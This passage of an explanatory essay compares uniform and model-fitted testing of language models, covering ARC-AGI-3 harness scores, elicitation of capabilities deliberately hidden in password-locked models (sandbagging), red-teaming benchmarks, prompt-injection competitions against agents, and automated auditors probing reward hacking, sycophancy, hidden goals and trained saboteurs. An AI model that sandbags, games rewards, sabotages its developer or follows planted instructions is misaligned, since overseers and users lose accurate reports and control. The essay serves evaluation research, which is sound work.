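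Replaying a session shows how much the help varies, but not how much the variation matters to a learner. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign learners to separate runs or to human examiners, then test who could solve new problems alone. Jangra and Muresan compared two ways of using a model, and Mikhelson surveyed students who had all taken the same kind of exam, so neither study answers that question. Cost should be less of an obstacle than in language tutoring, because only one group would need human examiners.

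Until such results are available, a tester who needs comparable scores could use a model for work that people can check. Before the test, the model could write hints for hundreds of possible wrong answers, and a teacher could remove those that give the answer away. A fixed rule could then choose among the rest. During the test, the model could match what the learner says about her answer to a list of known misunderstandings, each with its own approved hint. Tom's remark about the card game would match nothing on the list the first time it came up, and the program could pass him to a person.

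## Testing what a language model can do: one set-up for all models or one fitted to each

People who test language models face the same choice as Tom's examiner. A model can only take in text or images and produce text, so a tester who wants it to play a game needs software that describes the game to the model, carries out its moves and records what has happened. This software, called the harness, supplies the model's inputs, memory and tools. Elicitation is the broader term for the prompts, tools and effort that go into getting a model to show what it can do.

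A tester can use the same harness for every model or fit the harness to each one. In September 2026, one organisation tested a model both ways and published both scores on the same day.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them. The score compares the player's moves with those of people who finished the same level, so it isn't just the share of games solved.

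According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, Astra can write notes, and only the notes it chooses to keep carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features OpenAI designed. One preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

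Suppose Astra works out on its twelfth move that a yellow tile opens a door and a red one doesn't. In the Standard harness, Astra may try the red tile again later if its note mentions only the yellow one. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra still has the reasoning that ruled out the red tile.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

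| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper. The most expensive cost $23,457, while the cheapest Standard run cost $26,098.

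In the Standard column, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so we can't tell from these figures whether the reversal was chance. A study with one examiner has the same problem. The difference between the harnesses is much less likely to be chance, since it is large and goes the same way at all six settings.

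### Which question each score answers

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable score because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. When it began verifying results, ARC Prize complained that companies and third parties had used different prompts and different selections of data, so readers couldn't compare their figures. It also thinks that a system with general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can as efficiently as a person, should manage the games under these conditions. The 99.9% score measures how well Astra does with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which would matter more to someone who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own products.

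OpenAI had already objected to the Standard score for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When they turned on two memory features, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

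They point out that OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. A harness that removes this reasoning from every model handicaps some models more than others, much as a naming test is harder for a child who has rarely had to name things for adults. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, and it recommends that anyone comparing models use the settings from its own products. But the tripled score is evidence that the effect is real, at least for Sol.

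ARC Prize refuses such settings because it wants to measure the model, not the cleverness of the people who built software around it. This resembles Budoff's complaint about improvising examiners. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-crafted harness on a game the harness had been built for, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The builders had evidently solved the first game themselves and put their solution into the software.

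That objection doesn't apply in the same way to the Provider Adapter harness. It preserves reasoning and shortens conversations, which would be useful in any long task, and Astra got its 99.9% on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, because ARC Prize's human players had no notepad but didn't forget their reasoning after every move.

ARC Prize tried a third arrangement, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra built separate programs to find a route, fight and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players had no such tools. A harness can add memory, tools or somebody's knowledge of the particular game, and the objection is weakest for memory and strongest for knowledge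 of the game.

### Whether other models got the same fitting

Much of the publicity compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admitted that it had printed the same comparison without saying so. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

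It is harder to say what Sol would have scored on the unpublished games with its memory features on, because the 38.3% comes from the public games. Still, that score suggests that part of the apparent jump from 7.8% to 99.9% came from the change of harness.

Fitting also raises the scores of other companies' models. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level. Nvidia's harness may have included much more than memory, so this doesn't show that Opus 5 is as good as Astra. But comparing Astra's fitted score with Opus 5's unfitted one is a poor way to judge which model is better. Even the Standard harness may not have tested the two companies' models on equal terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that part of the dispute in July was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of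 interface that lacked features Claude's interface offered.

In October and November, several models scored at or near the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on October 13, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on November 9, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% the next day, and GPT-6.2 at 100% on November 17. Other models from the same weeks scored near the bottom, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that results may come from either harness, but the list has one figure per model and no column for the harness. ARC Prize has promised to label each score, which matters most for the low ones. A score of 5% probably means that a model can't play the games if the harness was fitted to it, but in the Standard harness the model may have the same trouble as Sol.

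Testers can also use one rule to fit the set-up to each model. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, describes GDPx, a test of long professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. Each model had eight hours per task and, where possible, worked in its own maker's software for such work. Similarly, the Spanish program applies the same rule to every student but gives different hints depending on the student's mistake.

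The rule lets each model show more of what it can do, but the score then measures a product, not just the model. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and Astra third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters, which block some requests, held both of them back. When the three fields where the filters had intervened were left out, Astra came first. A company choosing a product would want the filters on during testing, while someone asking what Astra can do would want them off.

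### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

No one could have told from Astra's 62.7% alone how much ability the harness had failed to bring out. The other score showed it, but most tests have no second score, and a better harness might always bring out more. As with Tom, there is usually no independent record of the ability.

With language models, researchers can make that record. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Without it, the models imitate a much weaker one. Researchers can use the password to find out how good the model really is, then put the password away and see how much of that ability a method of elicitation brings out:

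share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without the password) / (score with the password − score without the password)

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right with the password and 30% without it. If a tester who doesn't have the password gets it to 70%, she has recovered 40 of the 50 missing points, or 0.8. This fraction directly measures sensitivity. We can't measure it this way with Tom, because nobody can teach a child to reason and then have him hide it completely until he hears a certain word. The tester can also start each method with a fresh copy of the model, which, unlike a child, has learnt nothing from the previous method.

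Greenblatt and colleagues mostly studied fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden ability fully. Budoff would ask whether the demonstrations had revealed the ability or taught it. Training a model on one hidden ability sometimes brought out others, including some locked with a different password. This is partial evidence that the training revealed abilities the model already had, since demonstrations of one skill can't easily have taught it another.

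Later results are more mixed, partly because researchers found other ways to hide an ability. *The Elicitation Game* introduced a second kind of locked model for testing elicitation methods. Researchers now often make such models by "circuit-breaking", which is training that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries several methods on both kinds, using two versions of Mistral, one of them trained to follow instructions. ("Sandbagging" is doing worse on a test than one could.) The figures are the rounded percentages of answers the models got right without the password.

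| Method | Password-locked, basic | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, basic | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester writes the start of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Further training of a small added part | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Further training of the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |

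Five worked examples worked well on the first two models and badly on the third, which did very well when the tester began the answer for it. The fourth model did poorly with all four methods, and the researchers' new method, which intervenes in the model's internal workings, reached only 39%. A tester who had used five worked examples for every model would have compared them under identical conditions but seriously underestimated the third. This is the closest parallel to Tom in the testing of models, and here the missed ability was measured.

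Further training did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, given what Greenblatt and colleagues had found. Details of the training, such as the number and quality of the demonstrations, may differ, so "fine-tuning" isn't one standard method. Results also varied between attempts. When the researchers trained the whole password-locked basic model, the average over five attempts was 28%, with a reported spread of plus or minus 17 points. A single attempt could have been badly misleading, even with the same training procedure and starting model.

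*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports better results from a method that alters the model's internal activity while it runs. Across eleven password-locked models, it recovered about as much as fine-tuning did. On locked models that other researchers had released, it recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for two Mistral models but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. Altering the activity in a random direction recovered almost nothing, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have unlocked the models. The researchers also tried the method on writing code, where an earlier study had found that only fine-tuning worked.

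These measurements hold for locks that researchers designed. Astra had no password, and lost reasoning lowered its score in the Standard harness. A method that opens every known lock might do nothing for a model with that problem, just as a list of hints tested on a hundred children may not help the next one. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning needs good demonstrations, which people may not be able to supply for tasks that a stronger model can do better than they can.

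Altering a model's internal activity requires direct access to the model, and companies such as OpenAI usually let outside testers only send requests. Those testers can change only the prompts, the examples and whatever settings the company offers.

### Counting the hints a model needs

A direct equivalent of Brown and Campione's method would give a model hints in a fixed order and count how many it needed. The closest published research seems to be on hints that models write for people, as in Jangra and Muresan's work.

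Such a study would be easy to set up, and it could check whether the number of hints needed reveals hidden ability, which researchers can't check with children. A password-locked model imitates a weaker one, so the two models have the same solo score but different abilities, like Vygotsky's two test-takers. A researcher could give both the same ladder of hints, perhaps a general nudge, one worked example, five worked examples, and then the start of the answer. If the locked model needed clearly fewer hints, the count would be detecting its hidden ability, but if both needed the same number, the ladder would be measuring something else.

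A researcher testing a language model can also find out what each hint does alone. When Maya solves the bead item after the second hint, nobody can tell whether she needed the first. With a model, the researcher can give the second hint to a fresh copy that has never had the first, and repeat this 20 times.

The Mistral results suggest that no single ladder of hints, running from less help to more, would suit all three models. The first few words of an answer helped the circuit-broken basic model far more than five worked examples did, although the examples look like more help. For the two password-locked models, the two kinds of help were about equal. A hint count relies on an order that suits every model.

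### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance is mostly about dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, where underestimating a model can be much worse than ranking it wrongly. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has the most detailed requirements. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. Companies that sign it accept that they will often have to assess serious risks with methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule a risk out.

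One of its appendices applies this to elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and the setting in which the developer expects others to use the model. Such methods include fine-tuning, prompting, providing tools and giving the model more computing time.

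The code therefore favours fitting the test to the model, and testers can use it to decide how much fitting is enough. Astra's 99.9% is the more relevant figure because people who might misuse the model can turn on the same memory features, which OpenAI documents for any developer, according to The Next Web. An elaborate harness that only a large company could build would matter less if the concern is a lone criminal than if it is a government.

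But each company that follows this advice will run its tests differently. The Future of Life Institute mentions a developer's results reported as "pass@5", which usually means that a model passes a task if at least one of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would then pass 83% of the time, if the attempts are independent. This is a sensible way to detect an ability that appears only occasionally, and another tester can repeat it exactly. However, a reader who compared this 83% with another company's 30% from single attempts would think that two equal models were very different.

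The code's safety chapter also expects evaluations to be reproducible. A fitted test can meet this expectation if the company describes it fully enough for somebody else to repeat it. Reproducibility doesn't make one company's results comparable with another's, though. The "state of the art" also changes, so a company that keeps to the code may need a different method next year, and part of any change in its scores will then come from the new method.

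*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that evaluators need to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. It treats elicitation as something to experiment on, because good prompts or access to tools can improve a model's performance long after training ends. Like the European code, it aims to avoid underestimating models, but it also provides a protocol for finding out how well the elicitation has worked.

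With either approach, a company can still try many set-ups and announce the best result. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's score as 99.9%, the highest of six scores with the same harness. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches Astra's score at maximum effort. The difference hardly matters here, but on a noisier test the best of six single runs could be well above the average. Two Stanford researchers quoted by The Next Web, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call rerunning tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing".

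*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell, Reuel and colleagues, proposes to deal with this problem through a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards. If a company had to write down its harness, number of attempts and rule for choosing a score before it saw any results, it could still fit the test closely to its model, but readers would know what it had fitted.

Registration would not show how much the result depends on the team that did the fitting. To measure this, a company could give identical copies of a model to two teams with the same number of hours and compare what they found. Neither team would work with a model the other had already taught, so the dependability formula would apply more cleanly than it does to two examiners and a child. If the model had a known hidden ability, the comparison would also show how much both teams had missed.

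## Red-teaming language models: scripted attack sets and human testers

Red-teaming has the opposite aim to elicitation. Testers try to make a language model do something its developer prohibits, such as helping with a cyberattack or sending a user's private files to a stranger, so that the developer can fix the weakness before somebody exploits it. They can send every model the same list of attacks, or work on one model and choose each message after reading its last reply.

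### A fixed list and a person who reads the replies

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its chatbot will reveal one customer's details to another. In a scripted test, a program sends the chatbot 400 prepared messages, each in a new conversation, and a grader marks whether each reply reveals another customer's details. If 12 replies do, the attack success rate is 3%. The bank can send the same 400 messages to next year's chatbot and compare the two rates.

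A human tester reads each reply before deciding what to write next. If the chatbot refuses in a way that suggests it has misunderstood who is asking, she can follow up, as Tom's examiner could have asked about the blue card. She ends up with a few conversations and an opinion about where the chatbot is weak.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people spent up to 45 minutes each trying to draw harmful output from a model. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. An attempt took 6.7 exchanges on average, with a range of 1 to 26. The participants found the work tiring and upsetting.

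Expert testers are also expensive, whereas rerunning a script costs very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tested a defence for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), used seven professional testers for a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000, or roughly $140 an hour.

Published results from human and automated testers often differ in more than who did the testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared the instructions given to each in earlier exercises. Instructions for people tended to be long and to focus on a field in which the testers were experts, such as healthcare, while those for automated testers usually asked for harm in general. People also mostly tested chatbots through an ordinary chat window, while the programs attacked a wider range of systems. Comparing human and automated testers therefore requires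 a study in which both attacked the same targets.

### The standard sets

Early automated red-teaming had no standard test. *HarmBench* (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work, which made it hard to compare results between teams. HarmBench offered everyone the same 400 harmful requests and the same grading.

It is old for the field, but researchers still build on it. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) lists HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM as widely used safety tests, and complains that all three send only a single message, which understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it gains if companies worry about this risk, but the complaint about the design is accurate for at least AILuminate's attack test.

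AILuminate comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared benchmarks. It grades a model's safety on ordinary prompts and again on the same kinds of prompts under attack. MLCommons calls the drop between the two grades the resilience gap. All 39 models in the first round did worse under attack. This design compares each model with itself, as Budoff's compared each child before and after coaching.

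The attack test is less settled than the ordinary test. Version 0.5 covers only English and single messages, and MLCommons says the grader's error rates are too high for important decisions. MLCommons also keeps the attacks secret and has removed the names of the systems from the published results, so a buyer can't use them to choose between two products. It planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still described the attack test as a draft on its website.

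In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tried a different measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models, tested under identical conditions, reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A price is easier to interpret than a percentage for judging which attackers a safeguard would stop.

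Designers can also build a script from attacks that people improvised. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a month-long competition in spring 2025. More than 62,000 succeeded, about one in 29. The organisers then built a fixed benchmark from the competition's data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that it achieved a success rate of nearly 100% against all the agents they tested. Aljaafreh and Lantolf had similarly built a scale from tutoring that had already happened. But a test that almost every model fails is of little use for ranking models.

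The difficulty of such a script also depends on which model the testers were attacking when they wrote it. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that in a later competition, attacks that had beaten a robust model were likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten a weak model seldom worked on robust ones. A script developed on a weak model could therefore make a strong one look safer than it is.

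### What an attack success rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each estimates it accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Red-teaming studies often make comparisons of this kind.

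Their clearest example is a study that compared two attacks on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the researchers had collected 392 replies to each harmful request and counted a success if the most harmful-looking one broke the rules. For the second, they had used one reply per request. If p is the chance that a single reply breaks the rules and the replies are independent, then

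chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 98%. An attack that works once in a hundred tries can therefore look almost perfect, and the two figures are little help in judging which attack is stronger.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the plain requests, with no attack, to one of the models from a large comparison of 17 attack methods. They collected 50 replies to each request, and for 83% of the requests at least one reply broke the rules. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% with about 50 tries. The graders differed slightly, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the best method's apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

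The requests must also be ones that a model should refuse. The same comparison reported that attacks on political topics succeeded over 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "harmful" political requests and judged that answering one would clearly break the company's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answered all ten would have had a 100% attack success rate, even though only one answer clearly broke the policy.

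Finally, the grader has to make the same mistakes with every model. For single tries,

expected success rate = c × t + f × (1 − t)

where t is the true rate, c is the share of real violations that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but one model's measured rate is 46% and the other's is 60%. Those figures imply the following errors.

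| | Violations caught (c) | Harmless replies flagged (f) | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 50% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

The grader judges one model's style of reply more accurately than the other's. Reporting that the grader is 80% accurate would hide this difference, and using the same grader for both models doesn't remove it.

Graders can differ much more than this. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested graders on 596 replies that people had already labelled. A program trained to spot harmful replies caught 97% of them, while three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. Researchers who graded the same replies with different models could therefore report success rates that differed tenfold.

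*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised graders on replies that models had produced under attack and found that they did little better than guessing. The researchers had 6,642 replies labelled, mostly by paid workers who had first passed a quiz. They included only replies that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any grader gets right. Accuracy over all replies would be higher. But the flagged replies are the ones that produce the headline figure, and by the researchers' counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The article prints the percentages the other way round, but its description of the scores supports the counts.)

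Repetition makes false alarms worse. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, attacks on a model that never breaks the rules will appear to succeed on about 32% of requests when each request gets 392 tries. Some attacks in the coin-flip study made up to 10,000 tries per request.

The labels in that study also record whether a model was willing to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work still counted as harmful. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model refuses, but it doesn't measure how much danger the model poses.

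### People and programs against the same targets

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the study most favourable to automation. The researchers work at Dreadnode, which runs a website where people try to make language models reveal a secret or do something else the models have been told not to do. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Each system confirms a success with a signed code, so graders' errors hardly affect the results.

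Mulla and colleagues counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. They found that users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they wrote programs to send attacks, compared with 47.6% of those in which they typed everything by hand. Only 347 cases, about 5%, involved any automation. Users solved 76.9% of the 160 cases that they automated entirely and 63.1% of the 187 in which they combined both methods.

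The table shows some of the challenges. The last column is an estimate based on the share of users who automated, which Mulla and colleagues report.

| Challenge | Users | Solved by hand | Solved with automation | Users who automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turtle | 87 | 8% | 75% | about 4 |
| probe | 107 | 17% | 80% | about 5 |
| puppeteer3 | 336 | 52% | 72% | about 34 |
| bear4 | 492 | 84% | 95% | about 39 |
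| extractor | 831 | 33% | 27% | about 15 |
| librarian | 82 | 41% | 25% | about 4 |

The largest advantages are based on four or five people. Users also chose their own method, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Skilled users may be more likely to write a program, which would make automation look more effective than it is. People may also turn to automation only after failing by hand, which would make it look less effective and might explain why the mixed cases went worse.

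Mulla and colleagues' method of identifying automation adds another bias. They initially classed any session of ten or fewer messages as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who sent three messages and lost interest counted as a failure of the manual method. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 messages and manual ones 8.0, so the result partly shows that more attempts lead to more successes. Sending more messages is a real advantage of programs, since few people would type 600, but it doesn't show that programs choose better messages.

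Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits tasks that require trying many variations, and that people do better when a task calls for an imaginative idea. In their examples, a program got a chatbot to reveal part of a protected database on its 614th attempt, and a person got another chatbot's secret on the 12th attempt. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, though this may partly be because people had little reason to write a program for an easy challenge.

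The evidence about which kinds of task suit automation is weaker than the examples suggest. Mulla and colleagues cite one challenge as an example of systematic exploration, where automation should excel, but report that people solved it 6.7 times faster than automated attacks did. They also say that automated solutions to the database challenge were twice as fast as manual ones, although their table shows that nobody solved it by hand.

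In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human entrants in a prize competition did better than an automated search in which one language model kept revising its attacks after reading the target's responses. The two had 29 scenarios in common. In each, the attacker had to plant text in something an AI agent would read, such as an email, and make the agent carry out an instruction its user hadn't given.

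In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of scenarios with up to 800 tries each. But hundreds of people could attempt each scenario and the search had only one run, so people had many more chances to have a lucky idea. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. One run of the search was about as good as a strong individual, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would do considerably better.

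The competition also shows why success rates from human testers are hard to compare. The researchers ran one scenario with and without a filter designed to detect attacks, using six target models. Against five of the six, people succeeded on a larger share of attempts with the filter on. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without it. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions of the scenario, or because the same people had learned from the first, rather than because the filter helped the attackers.

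### What a success and a clean result support

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that some red-teaming isn't meant to measure anything. A tester may only want an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure can happen, and one success is enough for that. In CAISI's account of the later competition, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. This shows that each model could fail but not which was safest, although the number of successes differed sharply between them.

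Scripted rates can be compared if the prompts, the grader and the number of tries are the same, but the comparison holds only for attacks like those on the list. *The Attacker Moves Second*, for example, tested several models with a single fixed attack and then with the automated search. One target was a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers had trained to resist such fixed attacks.

| Model and defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
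|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3, trained to resist | 5% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detector | 0% | 89% |

The extra training made Llama seven times safer against the fixed attack but hardly helped against the search. Both comparisons matched the number of tries and the way of judging success, so neither is wrong, but anyone who relied on the fixed attack alone would have greatly overestimated the protection.

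Testers at CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap by hand. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes their work on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed attacks for this model on some tasks and measured them on others, which made the test fair. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces. But using the same attacks on a different model and reporting a low success rate would repeat the original mistake, because nobody would have looked for that model's weaknesses.

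CAISI also repeated each attack in a set 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had a 57% chance on each try, at least one of the 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. Some attacks must therefore work nearly always and others almost never, so a tester learns more from extra tries on some tasks than on others.

The zeros in the table prove little. If the bank's chatbot resists all 400 messages, its true failure rate on similar messages could still, statistically, be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 failures per million. That limit doesn't apply to messages unlike those on the list.

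A clean result from a human tester is no more reliable. The best individual in the prize competition failed in about a quarter of scenarios where somebody else succeeded. If the bank had hired only that person, they would have reported several vulnerable systems as secure. Relying on one tester is another case of NCME's "problem of one".

### Automated auditors that adapt

A language model can also take the human tester's place. In Petri, a widely used tool, one model acts as the auditor. Given a description of the behaviour to look for, it invents a situation, talks to the model under test and decides each move based on the replies. A third model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10. The auditor can adapt as freely as one of Feuerstein's examiners, and it can run thousands of tests.

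Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how much the scores depend on the auditor. They used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, to test two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5 itself, and ran 20 audits for each combination. They averaged the scores from three other models, which served as judges. The behaviours scored included reward hacking, here meaning using an unintended shortcut on an impossible programming task, and sycophancy, here meaning supporting a bad change to a program because the user insists.

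| Behaviour | Model under test | Score with GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Score with Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Someone who had used only GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor would have reported almost no reward hacking in either model. Changing the auditor raised one model's sycophancy score and lowered the other's, so the difference between the auditors isn't simply that one is more persuasive.

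Small changes to what the auditor could read had even larger effects. Other researchers had found that giving the auditor a real program to use as inspiration makes tests more realistic. When Slater and colleagues did this, Grok's reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when Grok was also the auditor. When they gave the auditor records of how the model under test had behaved on a related benchmark, Grok's score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor.

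Tailoring probably explains little of that second result, although the auditor had information about the particular model it was testing. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the summary of the benchmark, without any records of the model's behaviour, they found most of the same rise. The auditor had probably learned what reward hacking looks like and how to set up a task that encourages it, which would help with any model. The effect of the records also disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking in another way. Their check separates the content of the help from its fit to the individual, which the Calgary experiment with preschool children couldn't do.

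Scores also varied between runs of the same audit. Slater and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow harmful instructions hidden among ordinary tasks. With Grok in both roles, 20 audits gave an average score of 6.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 7.9. This implies a standard deviation of about 3.3 points on a scale with a nine-point range, so a single audit would have been nearly useless. Narrowing the interval to half a point on either side would take about 165 audits. Scores varied much less for other combinations, so a tester has to run a pilot to find out how many audits she needs.

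The judges agreed with one another only moderately (0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In the test of harmful instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's own safeguards often stopped it from acting as the auditor, so Slater and colleagues had to leave those results out. They advise Petri users to try several auditors first.

Testing auditors on a model with a known problem shows how often they find it. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged teams of human researchers to discover it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated investigator later solved the same challenge 13% of the time. It tended to settle on an early guess and stop considering others. When Anthropic ran many investigators at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

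The gain is smaller than it might seem. If the runs were independent and pooling always preserved a correct answer, four investigators would reach 43%. If "many" means more than four, either the investigators tend to make the same wrong guess or pooling sometimes discards the right one. Anthropic also used this challenge while developing the investigator, so the rate on an unfamiliar model might be lower.

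People and automated auditors can also work together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a person working with an automated auditor to examine five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. The person identified all three and didn't accuse either of the others. However, the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result doesn't show that the same audit would catch a model that hid its sabotage.

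### Starting again from the same state

Unlike Tom, a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone has deliberately stored it, so twenty testers can each start with it in the same state. For this reason, Anthropic ran each of its auditing agents 16 times on every model with every set of tools.

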